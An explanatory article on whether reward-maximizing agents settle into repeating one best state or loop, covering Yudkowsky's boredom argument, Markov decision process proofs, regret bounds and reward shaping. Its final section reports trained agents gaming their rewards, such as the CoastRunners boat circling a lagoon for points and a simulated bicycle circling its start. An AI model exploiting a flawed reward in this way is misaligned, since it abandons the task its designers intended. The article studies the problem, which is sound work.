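# Do Maximizers of State Rewards End Up Repeating One Best State?

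## The fear of one best moment repeated, and the argument behind it

In decision theory, a maximizer is an agent that compares the futures open to it and picks the one with the highest score. The standard mathematics of such agents dates from the operations research of the 1950s and now underlies reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems by reward. It assigns a number to every state of the world and scores a future by adding up the numbers for the states at each step. Under a few simple assumptions, the highest-scoring future is one in which the world reaches a single state, or a cycle of states, and repeats it forever.

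Some writers on the long-term future fear this kind of outcome. In *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), an American writer on the risks of AI, argued that a future shaped by anything less than a detailed inheritance of human values would contain almost nothing of worth. His first example was boredom, by which he meant the human wish not to do the same thing again and again. He thought a mind that had nearly all human values and lacked only this wish would spend the rest of time, in every region it could affect, "replaying a single highly optimized experience, over and over and over again."

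The mind in this scenario still cares about pleasure, love and discovery, or whatever else made the experience so good. A human might be glad to live through that experience once, but the problem starts when the mind repeats it.

### Why exploring does not prevent it

An obvious reply is that boredom is useful. An animal that never tires of its usual feeding ground never finds a better one, so perhaps any capable mind would need something like boredom to succeed. Yudkowsky had answered this earlier the same month in *In Praise of Boredom*, where he ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the human qualities without which the future would lose most of its value.

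The answer is that a mind can explore without a taste for novelty. Humans evolved that taste because it made them explore, and they now want novelty for its own sake, much as they enjoy sex while using birth control. A different mind could calculate when exploring would, in expectation, serve its goals better than not exploring, and explore only then.

Yudkowsky's example is a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Early on, it devotes a large share of its resources to finding better ways to harvest matter and make paperclips, while always using the best method it has found so far. As research brings smaller improvements, it does less research and more manufacturing, until it does almost nothing but apply one method. Yudkowsky extends the idea to aliens without the human kind of boredom. Their whole civilization might play the most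 exciting level of the most exciting video game it ever discovered, again and again, perhaps while unconscious machines look for a better game.

*In Praise of Boredom* accepts repetition at very low and very high levels. Breathing and the laws of physics repeat, but they are low-level processes that support everything else. Thinking also repeats, at a very high level, but it leaves room for an immense variety of thoughts. Novelty matters between these two extremes, where an activity can teach something new. Slightly changing a game level's pixel colours on each play doesn't add this kind of novelty, because the player is still playing the same level.

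Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later explained the argument's mechanism more explicitly in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They start from a textbook problem in which a row of levers pays out rewards and there is too little time to pull them all. The best strategy is to try some of the levers, learn how much the payouts vary, and then pull one lever until time runs out.

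A rough calculation shows how lopsided that split can be. Suppose each lever always gives the same reward, unknown before the first pull and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The best lever so far gives 0.9. An untried lever gives 0.5 on average, so testing one gives up 0.4 on average. It has a one in ten chance of beating 0.9, by 0.05 on average, so the expected gain is 0.005 on every later pull. The test is worth making if more than 80 pulls remain. A longer future justifies more tests, but their number grows only with the square root of the number of pulls. An agent with a trillion pulls left would try about a million levers, using a millionth of its time, and spend the rest on a single lever.

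Yudkowsky and Soares give a larger example of the same pattern, in which a superintelligence wants tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It cannot calculate the tastiest recipe in advance, so it might devote a million years and one galaxy to trying every plausible cheesecake, never the same one twice. Once it expected only negligible improvements, it would turn the remaining galaxies into copies of the best cheesecake and eat those until the end of time. The example assumes that tastiness stays stable once the agent has learned it and that the agent's preferences include no penalty for boredom. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that they do not expect real AI systems to have goals this simple.

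### The terms of a more formal argument

In the lever and cheesecake cases, the agent starts out ignorant and settles on one option once further learning is no longer worthwhile. A second argument, which does not appear in Yudkowsky's essays, reaches a similar conclusion about an agent that knows from the start what each action will do and what each outcome is worth. It uses the Markov decision process, a model in which an agent repeatedly observes the state of the world, acts and receives a reward, and the world then enters a new state.

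The example of a cottage in winter can introduce the vocabulary. The cottage has three rooms in a row: a kitchen, an unheated hall, and a sitting room with a gas fire that never goes out. Every minute, the one person in the cottage either stays in the same room or walks into an adjoining one.

A *state* is a description of the world at one moment that contains everything relevant to what can happen next. In the cottage, the state is the room the person is in. If the fire burned logs, the state would also have to include the amount of wood left. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) includes this requirement in its model, in which the current state and the chosen action together determine the probability of every possible next state. The cottage is a simpler case, a *deterministic world*, in which each action in a given state has exactly one result.

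A *state reward* is a number that an agent receives for being in a state, whatever came before. Suppose the reward measures warmth, and a person gets 6 in the kitchen, 0 in the hall, and 10 in the sitting room. They get 10 there whether they have just come in from the cold or have been sitting by the fire for days. A value that depends on what came before, such as boredom, is a *history-dependent value*.

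A *policy* is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each situation. In the most general form that Grand-Clément describes, the choice can depend on all past states and actions. Under a *stationary policy*, it depends only on the current state, not on the date or the past. "From the kitchen go to the hall, from the hall go to the sitting room, in the sitting room stay" is a stationary policy. Someone pacing from one end of the cottage to the other isn't following a stationary policy, because in the hall they have to remember which room they just left.

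In the standard model, the extra memory does not increase the reward an agent can achieve, even in complicated worlds. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) note in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* that there is always a stationary policy that does as well as any policy with access to the whole history.

An endless future makes the adding up awkward. Staying in the kitchen earns 6 + 6 + 6 and so on, sitting by the fire earns 10 + 10 + 10 and so on, and both sums are infinite. One remedy is a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, usually written γ, by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step of delay. If the world passes through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and onward, and *r* is the state reward, the total is

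$$r(s_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2) + \gamma^3\, r(s_3) + \dots$$

and this total is finite. A factor near 1 describes a patient agent. For a person who starts in the kitchen with γ = 0.9, staying there is worth 60. Crossing the cold hall to the fire is worth 87: 6 for the present minute, 0 for the hall, and 81 for all the minutes by the fire. With γ = 0.5, staying is worth 12 and crossing only 11, so an impatient person remains in the kitchen. The two plans are level at γ = 0.6.

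The other remedy is the *average reward*, the long-run mean reward per step, with no discounting. By this measure the fire scores 10 and the kitchen 6, and the one minute in the hall has no effect because the average runs over endless time.

A *loop* is a sequence of states that returns to its start and then repeats, and its length is the number of steps. Walking back and forth between the hall and the fire is a loop of length two with an average reward of 5. Pacing the whole cottage is a loop of length four with an average reward of 4. A loop of length one is a *fixed point*, a state that the world enters and never leaves. A *holdable state* is one in which the agent can choose to stay, as the person can in any of the three rooms. It becomes a fixed point only if the agent does stay.

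### The premises

With these terms, the argument takes four premises.

1. The value of a future comes entirely from state rewards, added up over an endless run of steps with a discount factor or compared by their long-run average.
2. The number of possible states is finite.
3. The agent controls which state comes next.
4. The agent can reach the state with the highest reward, and can hold it.

The conclusion is that a sufficiently patient agent does best by going to that state and staying there forever.

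Among finitely many states, at least one has the highest reward. An agent can never collect more than this reward in a single step, and if it stays in that state, it collects this much in every step after it arrives. Any reward it gives up on the way there is a one-time loss. The person in the cottage puts up with one cold minute and then sits by the fire for good. If the agent cannot stay in its best state, the first three premises still imply that some best plan ends in a loop.

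*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) includes a small example of this. The paper studies which actions are best for most possible reward functions. Like the argument above, it assigns rewards to states and assumes that there are finitely many states. In the example, one state that the agent can stay in has a reward of 1, and every other state has a reward of 0. Under the best policies, the agent goes to the rewarded state and stays there. With a discount factor of one half, an agent that stays collects a total of 2 from arrival, while one that alternates between the rewarded state and a neighbour collects 4/3.

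Turner and colleagues point out that if an agent can stay in either of two states, no assignment of rewards to those states makes alternating between them strictly better than staying in one. Alternating is equally good only when the two states give the same reward, and then the agent has no reason to prefer variety or to avoid it.

### From repetition to worthlessness

By the agent's own measure, this ending is as good as any future can be, and the four premises do not imply that it is bad.

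The rewards could not settle the matter anyway. Grand-Clément observes that multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to every reward, leaves the best policies unchanged. If the rooms of the cottage scored −4, −10 and 0 instead of 6, 0 and 10, a patient person would still walk to the fire. The rewards rank futures for the agent, but they have no natural zero below which a future stops being worth having.

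The fear therefore also depends on the premise that a future which repeats one state forever is worth little or nothing, however good that state may be. This is a value judgement, and no theorem about optimal policies can establish it. Yudkowsky makes it without hesitation in *Value is Fragile*, where he describes the futures that follow from such a missing value as dull and pointless, and writes that when a single dimension of value is lost, "the Future becomes null."

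Yudkowsky also acknowledges that the standard exists in human brains, and that a mind built differently would have no reason to consult it. The supplement to the 2025 book makes the same argument in *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, which considers an AI that fills the universe with tiny titanium cubes. The question of how to have fun plays no part in what such an AI does, so the AI is not answering it wrongly.

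A commenter under *In Praise of Boredom* asked whether this standard was the human concept of boredom or only Yudkowsky's, since plenty of people seem happy to keep winning the same way year after year.

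## A small world with known rules: why the best plan ends in a loop

Whether a maximizer of state rewards would choose a repeating future is a mathematical question, even if people disagree about whether such a future is bad. A world of four states is enough to show how the proof works.

The agent starts in state A, which gives no reward, and moves from there to B or D. If it enters B, it stays there and gets a reward of 6 at every step. D gives 3 and leads to C, which gives 10 and leads back to D. C has the highest reward, but the agent can't stay there and has to go through D before each visit. Its only choice is at the start, between getting 6 at every step and alternating between 3 and 10.

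Counting from the step after A, staying in B is worth

$$6 + 6\gamma + 6\gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{6}{1-\gamma}$$

and the loop between D and C is worth

$$3 + 10\gamma + 3\gamma^2 + 10\gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{3+10\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

Multiplying both by 1 − γ² gives 6 + 6γ for B and 3 + 10γ for the loop. The loop is better when γ is greater than 3/4, and B is better when γ is smaller. The loop also has the higher average reward, 6.5 compared with 6.

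The impatient agent avoids the loop only because the poor state comes first. If A led to C instead of D, the loop would be worth (10 + 3γ)/(1 − γ²), which is more than B is worth at every discount factor.

### Why the past does not matter

We can compare two plans without a theorem, but a larger world allows infinitely many complicated ones. For example, the agent could go round one loop a hundred times, switch to another at a set time, and return to the first only if an earlier gamble had succeeded. One of these plans might conceivably beat every simple one.

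To see that none does, let *V*(*s*) be the highest total that any plan can collect from state *s* onward. This total doesn't depend on how or when the agent reached *s*, because the same actions are available, they lead to the same states and rewards, and each further step of delay multiplies rewards by the same factor γ. An agent that returns to *s* after a thousand steps therefore has the same possible futures as on its first visit. Measured from the start, their values are all multiplied by γ¹⁰⁰⁰, but their order is unchanged, so whatever plan was best on the first visit is still best.

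Any future from *s* consists of the reward for *s*, followed by a future from some next state *s*′ that begins one step later. This gives the Bellman equation, named after the American mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \max_{s'} V(s')$$

The maximum runs over the states that the agent can enter from *s*. With γ = 0.9, the solution for the small world is 60 at B, about 63.16 at D and about 66.84 at C. As a check, the value at D is 3 + 0.9 × 66.84, or about 63.16. An agent in A compares 60 with 63.16 and goes to D.

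The equation also supplies a stationary policy: in every state, move to the next state with the highest *V*. To check that it really collects *V*, apply the equation *n* times along the states it visits:

$$V(s_0) = r(s_0) + \gamma r(s_1) + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r(s_{n-1}) + \gamma^n V(s_n)$$

*V* is bounded and γⁿ falls towards zero as *n* grows, so the last term also falls towards zero. The rewards along the way therefore add up to *V*(*s*₀), the most any plan can get.

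Post and Ye (2013), in *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes*, trace the result to the Markov property, by which the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a proof of a slightly stronger form. If an agent has an optimal plan that uses a different rule at each step, it can use the rule from any one of those steps forever and lose nothing.

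### From a stationary policy to a loop

Suppose the world is deterministic and has *n* states. After *n* steps the agent has made *n* + 1 visits to states, counting the start, so it has visited some state at least twice. A stationary policy picks the same action on both visits, which leads to the same next state, and so on. The agent therefore repeats the stretch between the two visits forever.

Asadi, Chatterjee and de Raaij (2025), in *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, call the resulting course "lasso-shaped" because a path that visits no state twice leads into a loop. In the cottage, the path is the walk from the kitchen through the hall, and sitting by the fire is a loop of length one.

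The counting step works only with a finite number of states. With infinitely many, an agent may never visit the same state twice. However, *Joint typical periodic optimization* (2025) describes numerical work suggesting that even in chaotic systems, the best long-run average typically comes from a single repeating orbit.

### Cutting a loop into simple ones

The loop of a stationary policy never visits a state twice in one round, but other loops do. The person who paces the cottage from end to end, for example, goes through the hall twice in every round. Could a loop like this give a higher average reward than every simple loop?

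A loop that revisits states cannot have a higher average reward than the best loop that repeats none. Tranos and Proutiere (2021) give a short proof in *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning*. If you follow a loop until you first return to a state you have already visited, the stretch between the two visits is itself a loop that repeats no state. You can cut it out, join the loose ends, and continue until nothing remains. Pacing the cottage splits into a loop between the kitchen and the hall, with an average reward of 3, and a loop between the hall and the fire, with an average of 5. Both have length two, so the whole loop averages 4.

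In general, if a loop *C* falls apart into simple loops *C*ᵢ, each occurring *m*ᵢ times, and |*C*| stands for the length of a loop and *g*(*C*) for its average reward, then

$$g(C) = \sum_i \frac{m_i\,|C_i|}{|C|}\; g(C_i) \;\le\; \max_i\, g(C_i).$$

A weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so at least one of the simple loops is at least as good as the whole loop. If the whole loop is the best in this world, then so is that simple loop.

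The same cutting works on a plan that never repeats. If the agent acts in any way for *T* steps and we cut out each loop as it closes, the path that remains has no repeated states, so it is at most *n* states long. Each piece we cut out is a simple loop, and its average is at most *g*\*, the average of the best loop the agent can reach. The total reward is therefore at most *g*\**T* plus a constant, and the constant's effect on the average vanishes as *T* grows. So even a plan that uses memory, the current time step or randomness can't have a higher long-run average than the best simple loop.

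### How patient is patient enough

Once the agent is in its best state and can stay there, staying is optimal at any discount factor, because no other plan earns more reward at any step. The discount factor affects only what the agent does before it gets there.

A long journey to a higher reward may be worthwhile only if the discount factor γ is very close to 1. For example, an agent might choose between a reward of 9 at every step forever and a hundred steps at 0 followed by 10 at every step forever. The second option is better only if γ¹⁰⁰ is greater than 0.9, which requires a γ of about 0.999 or more.

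There is always some such threshold below 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, call it the Blackwell discount factor, after David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that some policy remains optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. Above the threshold, every policy that maximizes the discounted total also maximizes the average reward. Their argument starts from the fact that the value of a stationary policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two such values is therefore zero either everywhere or at only finitely many points. A finite world has finitely many stationary policies that make one definite choice in each state, so there is a last value of γ at which any of them change rank. That value is 3/4 in the world of A, B, C and D, and 0.6 in the cottage.

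If one rule changes so that the agent can stay in C, staying there is worth 10/(1 − γ), while going round the loop from C is worth (10 + 3γ)/(1 − γ²). Staying is worth more at every discount factor above zero, so the best plan no longer loops. Going through D to reach C is now worth 3 + 10γ/(1 − γ), which beats B when γ exceeds 3/7.

| Plan after leaving A | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.75 | γ = 0.9 | Average reward |
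|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in B | 12 | 24 | 60 | 6 |
| Alternate between D and C | 10.7 | 24 | 63.2 | 6.5 |
| Pass through D and stay in C | 13 | 33 | 93 | 10 |

The new option also changes what impatient agents do. With γ = 0.5, the agent used to settle in B, but now it accepts one step in D to reach C.

Tranos and Proutiere cover the general case. If rewards depend only on the state and the agent can stay in any state, the best loop is to stay in the one with the highest reward.

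To explain why, Turner and colleagues use a *visit distribution*, which lists how often the agent will be in each state, with later visits counting for less according to the discount factor. The total reward is the sum of each entry times its state's reward, so choosing a policy means choosing one of these lists.

Suppose D and C are both holdable, the agent starts in D, and γ is one half. If it stays in D, the list has 2 for D and 0 for C. If it moves to C and stays there, the list has 1 for each. If it alternates, the list has 4/3 for D and 2/3 for C, which is one third of the first list plus two thirds of the second. Whatever the rewards are, the total for alternating therefore lies between the totals for the two plans that stay in one state, so it can never beat both. Other discount factors change only the proportions of the mixture. This is why Turner and colleagues can say that alternating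 between two holdable states is never uniquely best. If D is holdable but C is not, the agent can't stay in C, and with rewards of 3 for D and 10 for C, alternating is strictly better than staying in D.

An observer can't tell from this which state the agent will settle in. Turner and colleagues prove that if a very patient agent can reach several states where it could stay, then under most rearrangements of the rewards it is at least as likely to end up elsewhere as in any given one of them.

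### Ties

The Bellman equation shows that some stationary policy is among the best plans, but other plans may be just as good. Suppose the agent again can't stay in C, and from there it can go to either D₁ or D₂, which both give 3 and both lead back to C. It could follow the binary digits of π, going to D₁ for a 0 and to D₂ for a 1, and never fall into a repeating pattern. It would earn the same total as an agent that always goes to D₁.

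So the theorem allows endless variety, but the agent has no reason to seek it. If D₂ gave a millionth less than D₁, a patient agent with a discount factor below 1 would never go there. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* also notes that stationary policies take less memory to store. A designer who needs only one optimal policy will probably pick the repetitive one.

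Exact ties are also fragile. Boone and Gaujal (2025) show in *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes* that, when rewards depend on both the state and the action taken there, the set of optimal choices in almost all worlds stays the same under any small enough change in the rewards. Those worlds have no ties that a tiny change would break, but symmetry could produce such a tie in one of the exceptions, for example between two identical rooms.

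Many more plans are optimal when the goal is the highest average reward. The person by the fire could take a walk to the kitchen after 10 minutes, another after 100, another after 1,000, and so on. The person loses about the same amount of warmth on each walk, but the walks become so rare that the average is still 10. This plan never settles into a loop, yet it has the same average as never getting up. With a discount factor below 1, each walk lowers the total, if only slightly. When there is just one best simple loop, the share of time spent on it approaches 100 per cent in every plan with the highest average.

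### Long loops

The assumptions so far don't guarantee a short loop. If twelve states form a ring and the agent can only move from each state to the next, it goes through all twelve, whatever their rewards. In general, a loop without repeated states can include every state in the world. In a large world, the loop could be so long that nobody living in it would notice the repetition.

The loop gets shorter as the agent gains more control over which state comes next. An agent that can go from any state to any state, including the one it is in, stays in the best one. If it can go to any state except the one it is in, it gets the highest average reward by alternating between the two best states, because adding a third cannot raise the average.

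When rewards depend on the moves, the best loop can be long even if every state can be reached from every other in one step. In *The min mean-weight cycle in a random network*, Mathieu and Wilson (2012) studied a network of *n* points with a one-way link from every point to every other. Each link has a random weight, drawn independently from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. They looked for the loop with the lowest average weight per link, which is the same as finding the highest average reward if each link's reward is minus its weight. As the network grows, the best loop stays at a bounded length with a probability of about 0.47. It has two links with probability 0.12 and three with probability 0.06. With the remaining probability of about 0.53, its length grows without limit.

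The split comes from a race between two quantities. There are many more long loops than short ones, but a given long loop is less likely to be cheap throughout. Mathieu and Wilson calculate that the expected number of loops with *k* links and an average cost below *c*/*n* is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{(ce)^k}{k^{3/2}}$$

where *e* is about 2.718. When *c* is below 1/*e*, this number shrinks quickly with length, so any loop that cheap is probably short. When *c* is above 1/*e*, it eventually grows with length, and long loops at that price are plentiful. If some short loop happens to come in under the threshold, it wins. If none does, the winner is a long loop just above it.

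The length of such a loop was an open question until Ding, Sun and Wilson (2015) showed, in *Supercritical minimum mean-weight cycles*, that it grows like the cube of the logarithm of *n*. For a million points that cube is about 2,600, though the actual length may differ from it by a constant factor. A loop of that size takes many steps to complete but covers only a small part of the network.

Treating every link as a state turns this problem into one with state rewards. But the agent then cannot stay in any state, and it can move only to links that begin where the current one ends, so it has less freedom of movement than it seemed to have. The prediction that an agent will settle in one state therefore depends on the agent being able to stay there, and on the reward coming from being in a state rather than from moving to it.

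### Chance and deadlines

If actions have uncertain results, the Bellman equation uses the maximum expected value over actions, and the same argument still shows that a stationary policy is optimal. But it no longer follows that the agent ends up in a loop, because the same action in the same state can now lead to different states.

Suppose that in the original small world, where the agent cannot stay in C, an attempt to move from D to C succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise leaves the agent in D for another step. The sequence of states then never settles into an exact cycle. But over the long run the agent spends 10/19 of its time in D and 9/19 in C, for an average reward of about 6.3, which is still higher than B's reward. If fewer than three in four attempts succeeded, the average would be lower than B's reward.

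Turner and colleagues describe such shares with *recurrent state distributions*, which record how often the agent visits each state in the limit of infinitely many steps. An ordinary loop is the special case in which the agent also visits the states in a fixed order. Chance can also make it unpredictable where the agent ends up, if an early accident can carry it into one of several regions that it cannot leave. The shares still approach fixed values within whichever region it reaches. The irregularity comes from the world, and a patient agent with a perfectly reliable way of staying in its best state will still stay there.

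A fixed end date undermines an earlier step in the argument, because the best action can then depend on the time left as well as the room. Suppose the person in the kitchen will leave the cottage after a known number of minutes, and adds up warmth without discounting. With three minutes to go, crossing to the fire gives 0 + 10 + 10 = 20 and staying in the kitchen gives 18, so the person should cross. With two minutes to go, crossing gives 10 and staying gives 12, so the person should stay. A rule based only on the room cannot get both cases right, and *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the loss from using such a rule in a world with a deadline can be significant.

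In the Bellman equation, a deadline makes the future from a state depend on when the agent reaches it. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* treats the deadline as a discount factor that drops to zero on a certain date. The deadline mostly affects the policy near the end. According to *Time-ordered free energy in correlated quantum systems* (2026), an optimal policy for a long but finite process has a stationary phase, in which the date makes no difference, and a non-stationary phase close to the end, when little reward remains. In the limit of an infinitely distant deadline, the policy doesn't depend on the date at all.

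Adding information to the state can restore the standard form. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the step number part of the state, so that "kitchen with three minutes to go" and "kitchen with two minutes to go" are different states. The state can also include memories of the past.

### Finding the best loop

Even with a proof that a best loop exists, the agent still has to find it. In 1978, the computer scientist Richard Karp published a method for deterministic worlds with a known map. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions. A more popular method is policy iteration, which Ronald Howard introduced in 1960. It starts from any stationary policy, calculates each state's value under that policy, switches every state at once to the action that looks best by those values, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

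Policy iteration does well in practice, but for decades nobody knew how many rounds it could need in a deterministic world. A long-standing conjecture was that it never needs more rounds than there are actions. Asadi and colleagues constructed worlds in which the number of rounds grows almost in proportion to the size of the world's description. In earlier examples, it had grown only about as fast as the square root of that size. The new examples were still compatible with the conjecture.

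Zhong and Ye (2026) then refuted it in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*. They built worlds with at most four actions per state in which the number of rounds policy iteration needs to find the best average reward grows exponentially with the number of states. In their version for discounted rewards, two actions per state are enough, and the successive policies run through the binary numbers in increasing order.

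The trouble comes from changing the actions in every state at once. Dantzig's rule, named after the inventor of the simplex method, changes only one action per round, the one that appears to offer the largest improvement. Post and Ye had proved that this rule needs only a polynomial number of rounds in deterministic worlds with discounting, and Zhong and Ye proved the same for the average reward.

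Computer scientists would therefore call the best loop easy to find, but these running times grow with the number of states. A world described by a hundred yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states, too many for any computer to list. An agent in such a world has to approximate, and the loop it settles into may not be the best one.

### When the agent has to learn the rewards

So far we have assumed that the agent knows what every state is worth. An agent that doesn't know has to try states out, and if the reward varies randomly from visit to visit, it learns little from a single try. Researchers measure the reward lost through not knowing as *regret*, the total that a fully informed agent would have collected minus the total that the learner collects.

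Tranos and Proutiere consider a learner that has the map of a deterministic world and does not know the average reward of each state. They require it to do reasonably well in every world it might turn out to be in, which rules out a learner that simply guesses the best state and happens to be right. For such a learner the regret after *T* steps grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of *T*. If rewards belong to states and the agent can hold any of them, the number of visits it must make to an inferior state *s* is about

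$$\frac{\log T}{\mathrm{KL}\big(r(s),\, r^*\big)}$$

where *r*\* is the average reward of the best state. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easily observations tell two distributions of rewards apart. It is small when they are nearly alike, so a state that is almost as good as the best one takes the most visits to rule out.

The logarithm arises because the best state can look inferior after an unlucky run of results. The probability of such a run falls exponentially with the number of visits, while the reward lost by being misled grows with the number of steps left. To balance the two, the learner has to add a fixed number of visits each time the horizon doubles.

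Suppose the best state gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, another gives 1 with probability 0.5, and both give 0 otherwise. The divergence is about 0.0204, so the formula gives 49 visits times the natural logarithm of *T*. Over a million steps, that makes about 680 visits to the worse state, or one step in 1,500. Over a trillion steps, it makes about 1,350 visits, or one step in 740 million. The agent never stops visiting the worse state, but the fraction of its time spent there approaches zero.

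In *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, Boone (2025) extended this analysis to finite worlds with chance, provided the agent can get from every state to every other. He constructed a learner whose regret matches the lower bound to leading order, including the constant. Almost all of that regret comes from deliberately taking worse actions to learn about them.

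In Boone and Gaujal's experiments, a standard learning algorithm explored in spells of poor play that kept getting longer, even late in a run. They kept the spells short by changing the rule for when the algorithm reconsiders its policy. They call such spells "generally inevitable", though they identify worlds where a learner can eventually stop exploring.

A learner of this kind never entirely stops testing, unlike in the cheesecake example, where testing stops once the expected improvements become negligible. Its future is endless and undiscounted, so an undetected mistake would lose it an unlimited amount of reward. With a discount factor below 1, total future reward is finite, and at some point another test may give up more reward than it is expected to gain. The agent can then stop testing for good, and the state it stays in may not be the best one.

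## Trained agents that went in circles for points

Programmers have seen learning agents settle into loops since at least the 1990s, usually while trying to train them to do something else. The best-known case involves a boat in a video game.

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a motorboat racing game. Human players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the racing well enough, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing agents. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes how the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way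 along the track. Its score was still on average 20 per cent higher than human players' scores, and higher than a boat can get by completing the course normally.

This example comes close to meeting the conditions of the loop theorem. A computer game has finitely many states, the agent controls its moves, and the points add up. The agent can't keep scoring by staying in one state, because a target gives points only when it is knocked down and then takes time to return. It therefore has to keep moving, as the agent in the small world did between D and C. Finishing the race would have ended the scoring. The agent learned a good loop in the lagoon and kept to it, but nobody showed that it was the best loop in the game.

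Some Atari games have the same weakness. An agent can get a very high score by cycling through small rewards without ever attempting what a person would consider the point of the game.

### The bicycle that never arrived

In an older case, an agent at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen learned to balance on a simulated bicycle (Randløv 1998, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, "How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). At each step the agent received the tilt of the bicycle, how fast the tilt was changing, and the position and speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean. The only feedback was a penalty for falling over. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres. On average the agent fell about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

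Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, added a destination a kilometre away. An agent that rides at random will almost never get that far, so it has almost no reward to learn from. They therefore gave it small rewards for riding towards the goal, but in their first experiments they did not penalize it for riding away. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes their report that the agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

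A little geometry shows why circling was rewarded. Suppose the agent earns one point for every metre it moves closer to a goal one kilometre away, and loses none for moving away. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it earns 60 points during the half of each lap that heads towards the goal. A lap is about 188 metres long, so circling earns roughly a third of a point per metre. Riding straight earns a full point per metre, but only for one kilometre. After about 3.1 kilometres of circling, whatever the radius, the agent has earned as much as it would by riding straight to the goal, and it can go on earning.

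### Charging for the way down

In *reward shaping*, engineers add rewards during training to steer an agent towards a goal it would otherwise rarely reach. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to do this safely. They give every state a score, called its *potential*, and reward the agent at each step for the change in potential, with a penalty when the potential falls.

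A staircase with heights 0, 1 and 2 is enough to show the effect. From the top, the agent can either stay or drop straight to the bottom. There is no discounting.

| Move | Change in height | Paying only for rises | Paying for every change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Up | 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Drop | 2 to 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Whole round | none | 2 | 0 |

If only rises count, repeating "up, up, drop" earns 2 every three steps indefinitely, while staying at the top earns nothing. If the drop subtracts 2, each round earns 0. Any other loop also earns 0, since it ends at the height where it began.

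With a discount factor γ, the payment for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ has to be γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), where Φ is the potential. If we add up these payments over *T* steps, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

In a finite world the potential is bounded, so the first term on the right goes to zero as *T* grows. This leaves −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to every plan's total, so the best plan stays the same.

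On the staircase with γ = 0.9, the rewards for "up, up, drop" are 0.9, 0.8 and −2, which after discounting sum to 0.9 + 0.72 − 1.62 = 0. If the agent climbs and stays at the top, it receives the same 0.9 + 0.72, then a penalty of 0.2 at every step it stays there. Those penalties also have a discounted total of 1.62, so the sum is again 0.

It is easy to forget the γ in the formula and reward the same agent for the plain change in height. The first round then gives it 1 + 0.9 − 1.62 = 0.28, because the fall comes last and counts for less. Circling is not the best plan, since climbing and staying earns 1.9, but the agent now gets something for being high up. Rearranging the sum shows that, apart from a constant, the plain change is equivalent to a state reward of (1 − γ)Φ at every step after the first move. An agent with a goal elsewhere might therefore stop at the top of the stairs.

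Klassen gives an example in which a shaping reward outweighs the goal. A bicycle has to move right along a row of places to a goal worth 100 points, and it loses 1 point per step. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step to the right. Each step to the right then earns 2 points and each step back loses 1, so going right and back earns 1. Without discounting, the bicycle can earn more by repeating this enough times than from any prize at the end of the row. If the designer instead assigns the places potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and rewards the change in potential, the bicycle loses the 3-point bonus whenever it steps back. Going right and back then loses 2 points, the same as with no bonus.

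Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them all, can make a worse policy look best in some world unless the designer knows more about that world. Their theorem allows many potentials, and Klassen points out that the ideal one would be the value *V* from the Bellman equation. The shaped reward would then be zero for the best available step and negative for any worse one, so the agent would never have to look further than one step ahead. But a designer who knew *V* would have little need to train an agent, and in practice designers have to use a rough estimate, such as the distance to the goal.

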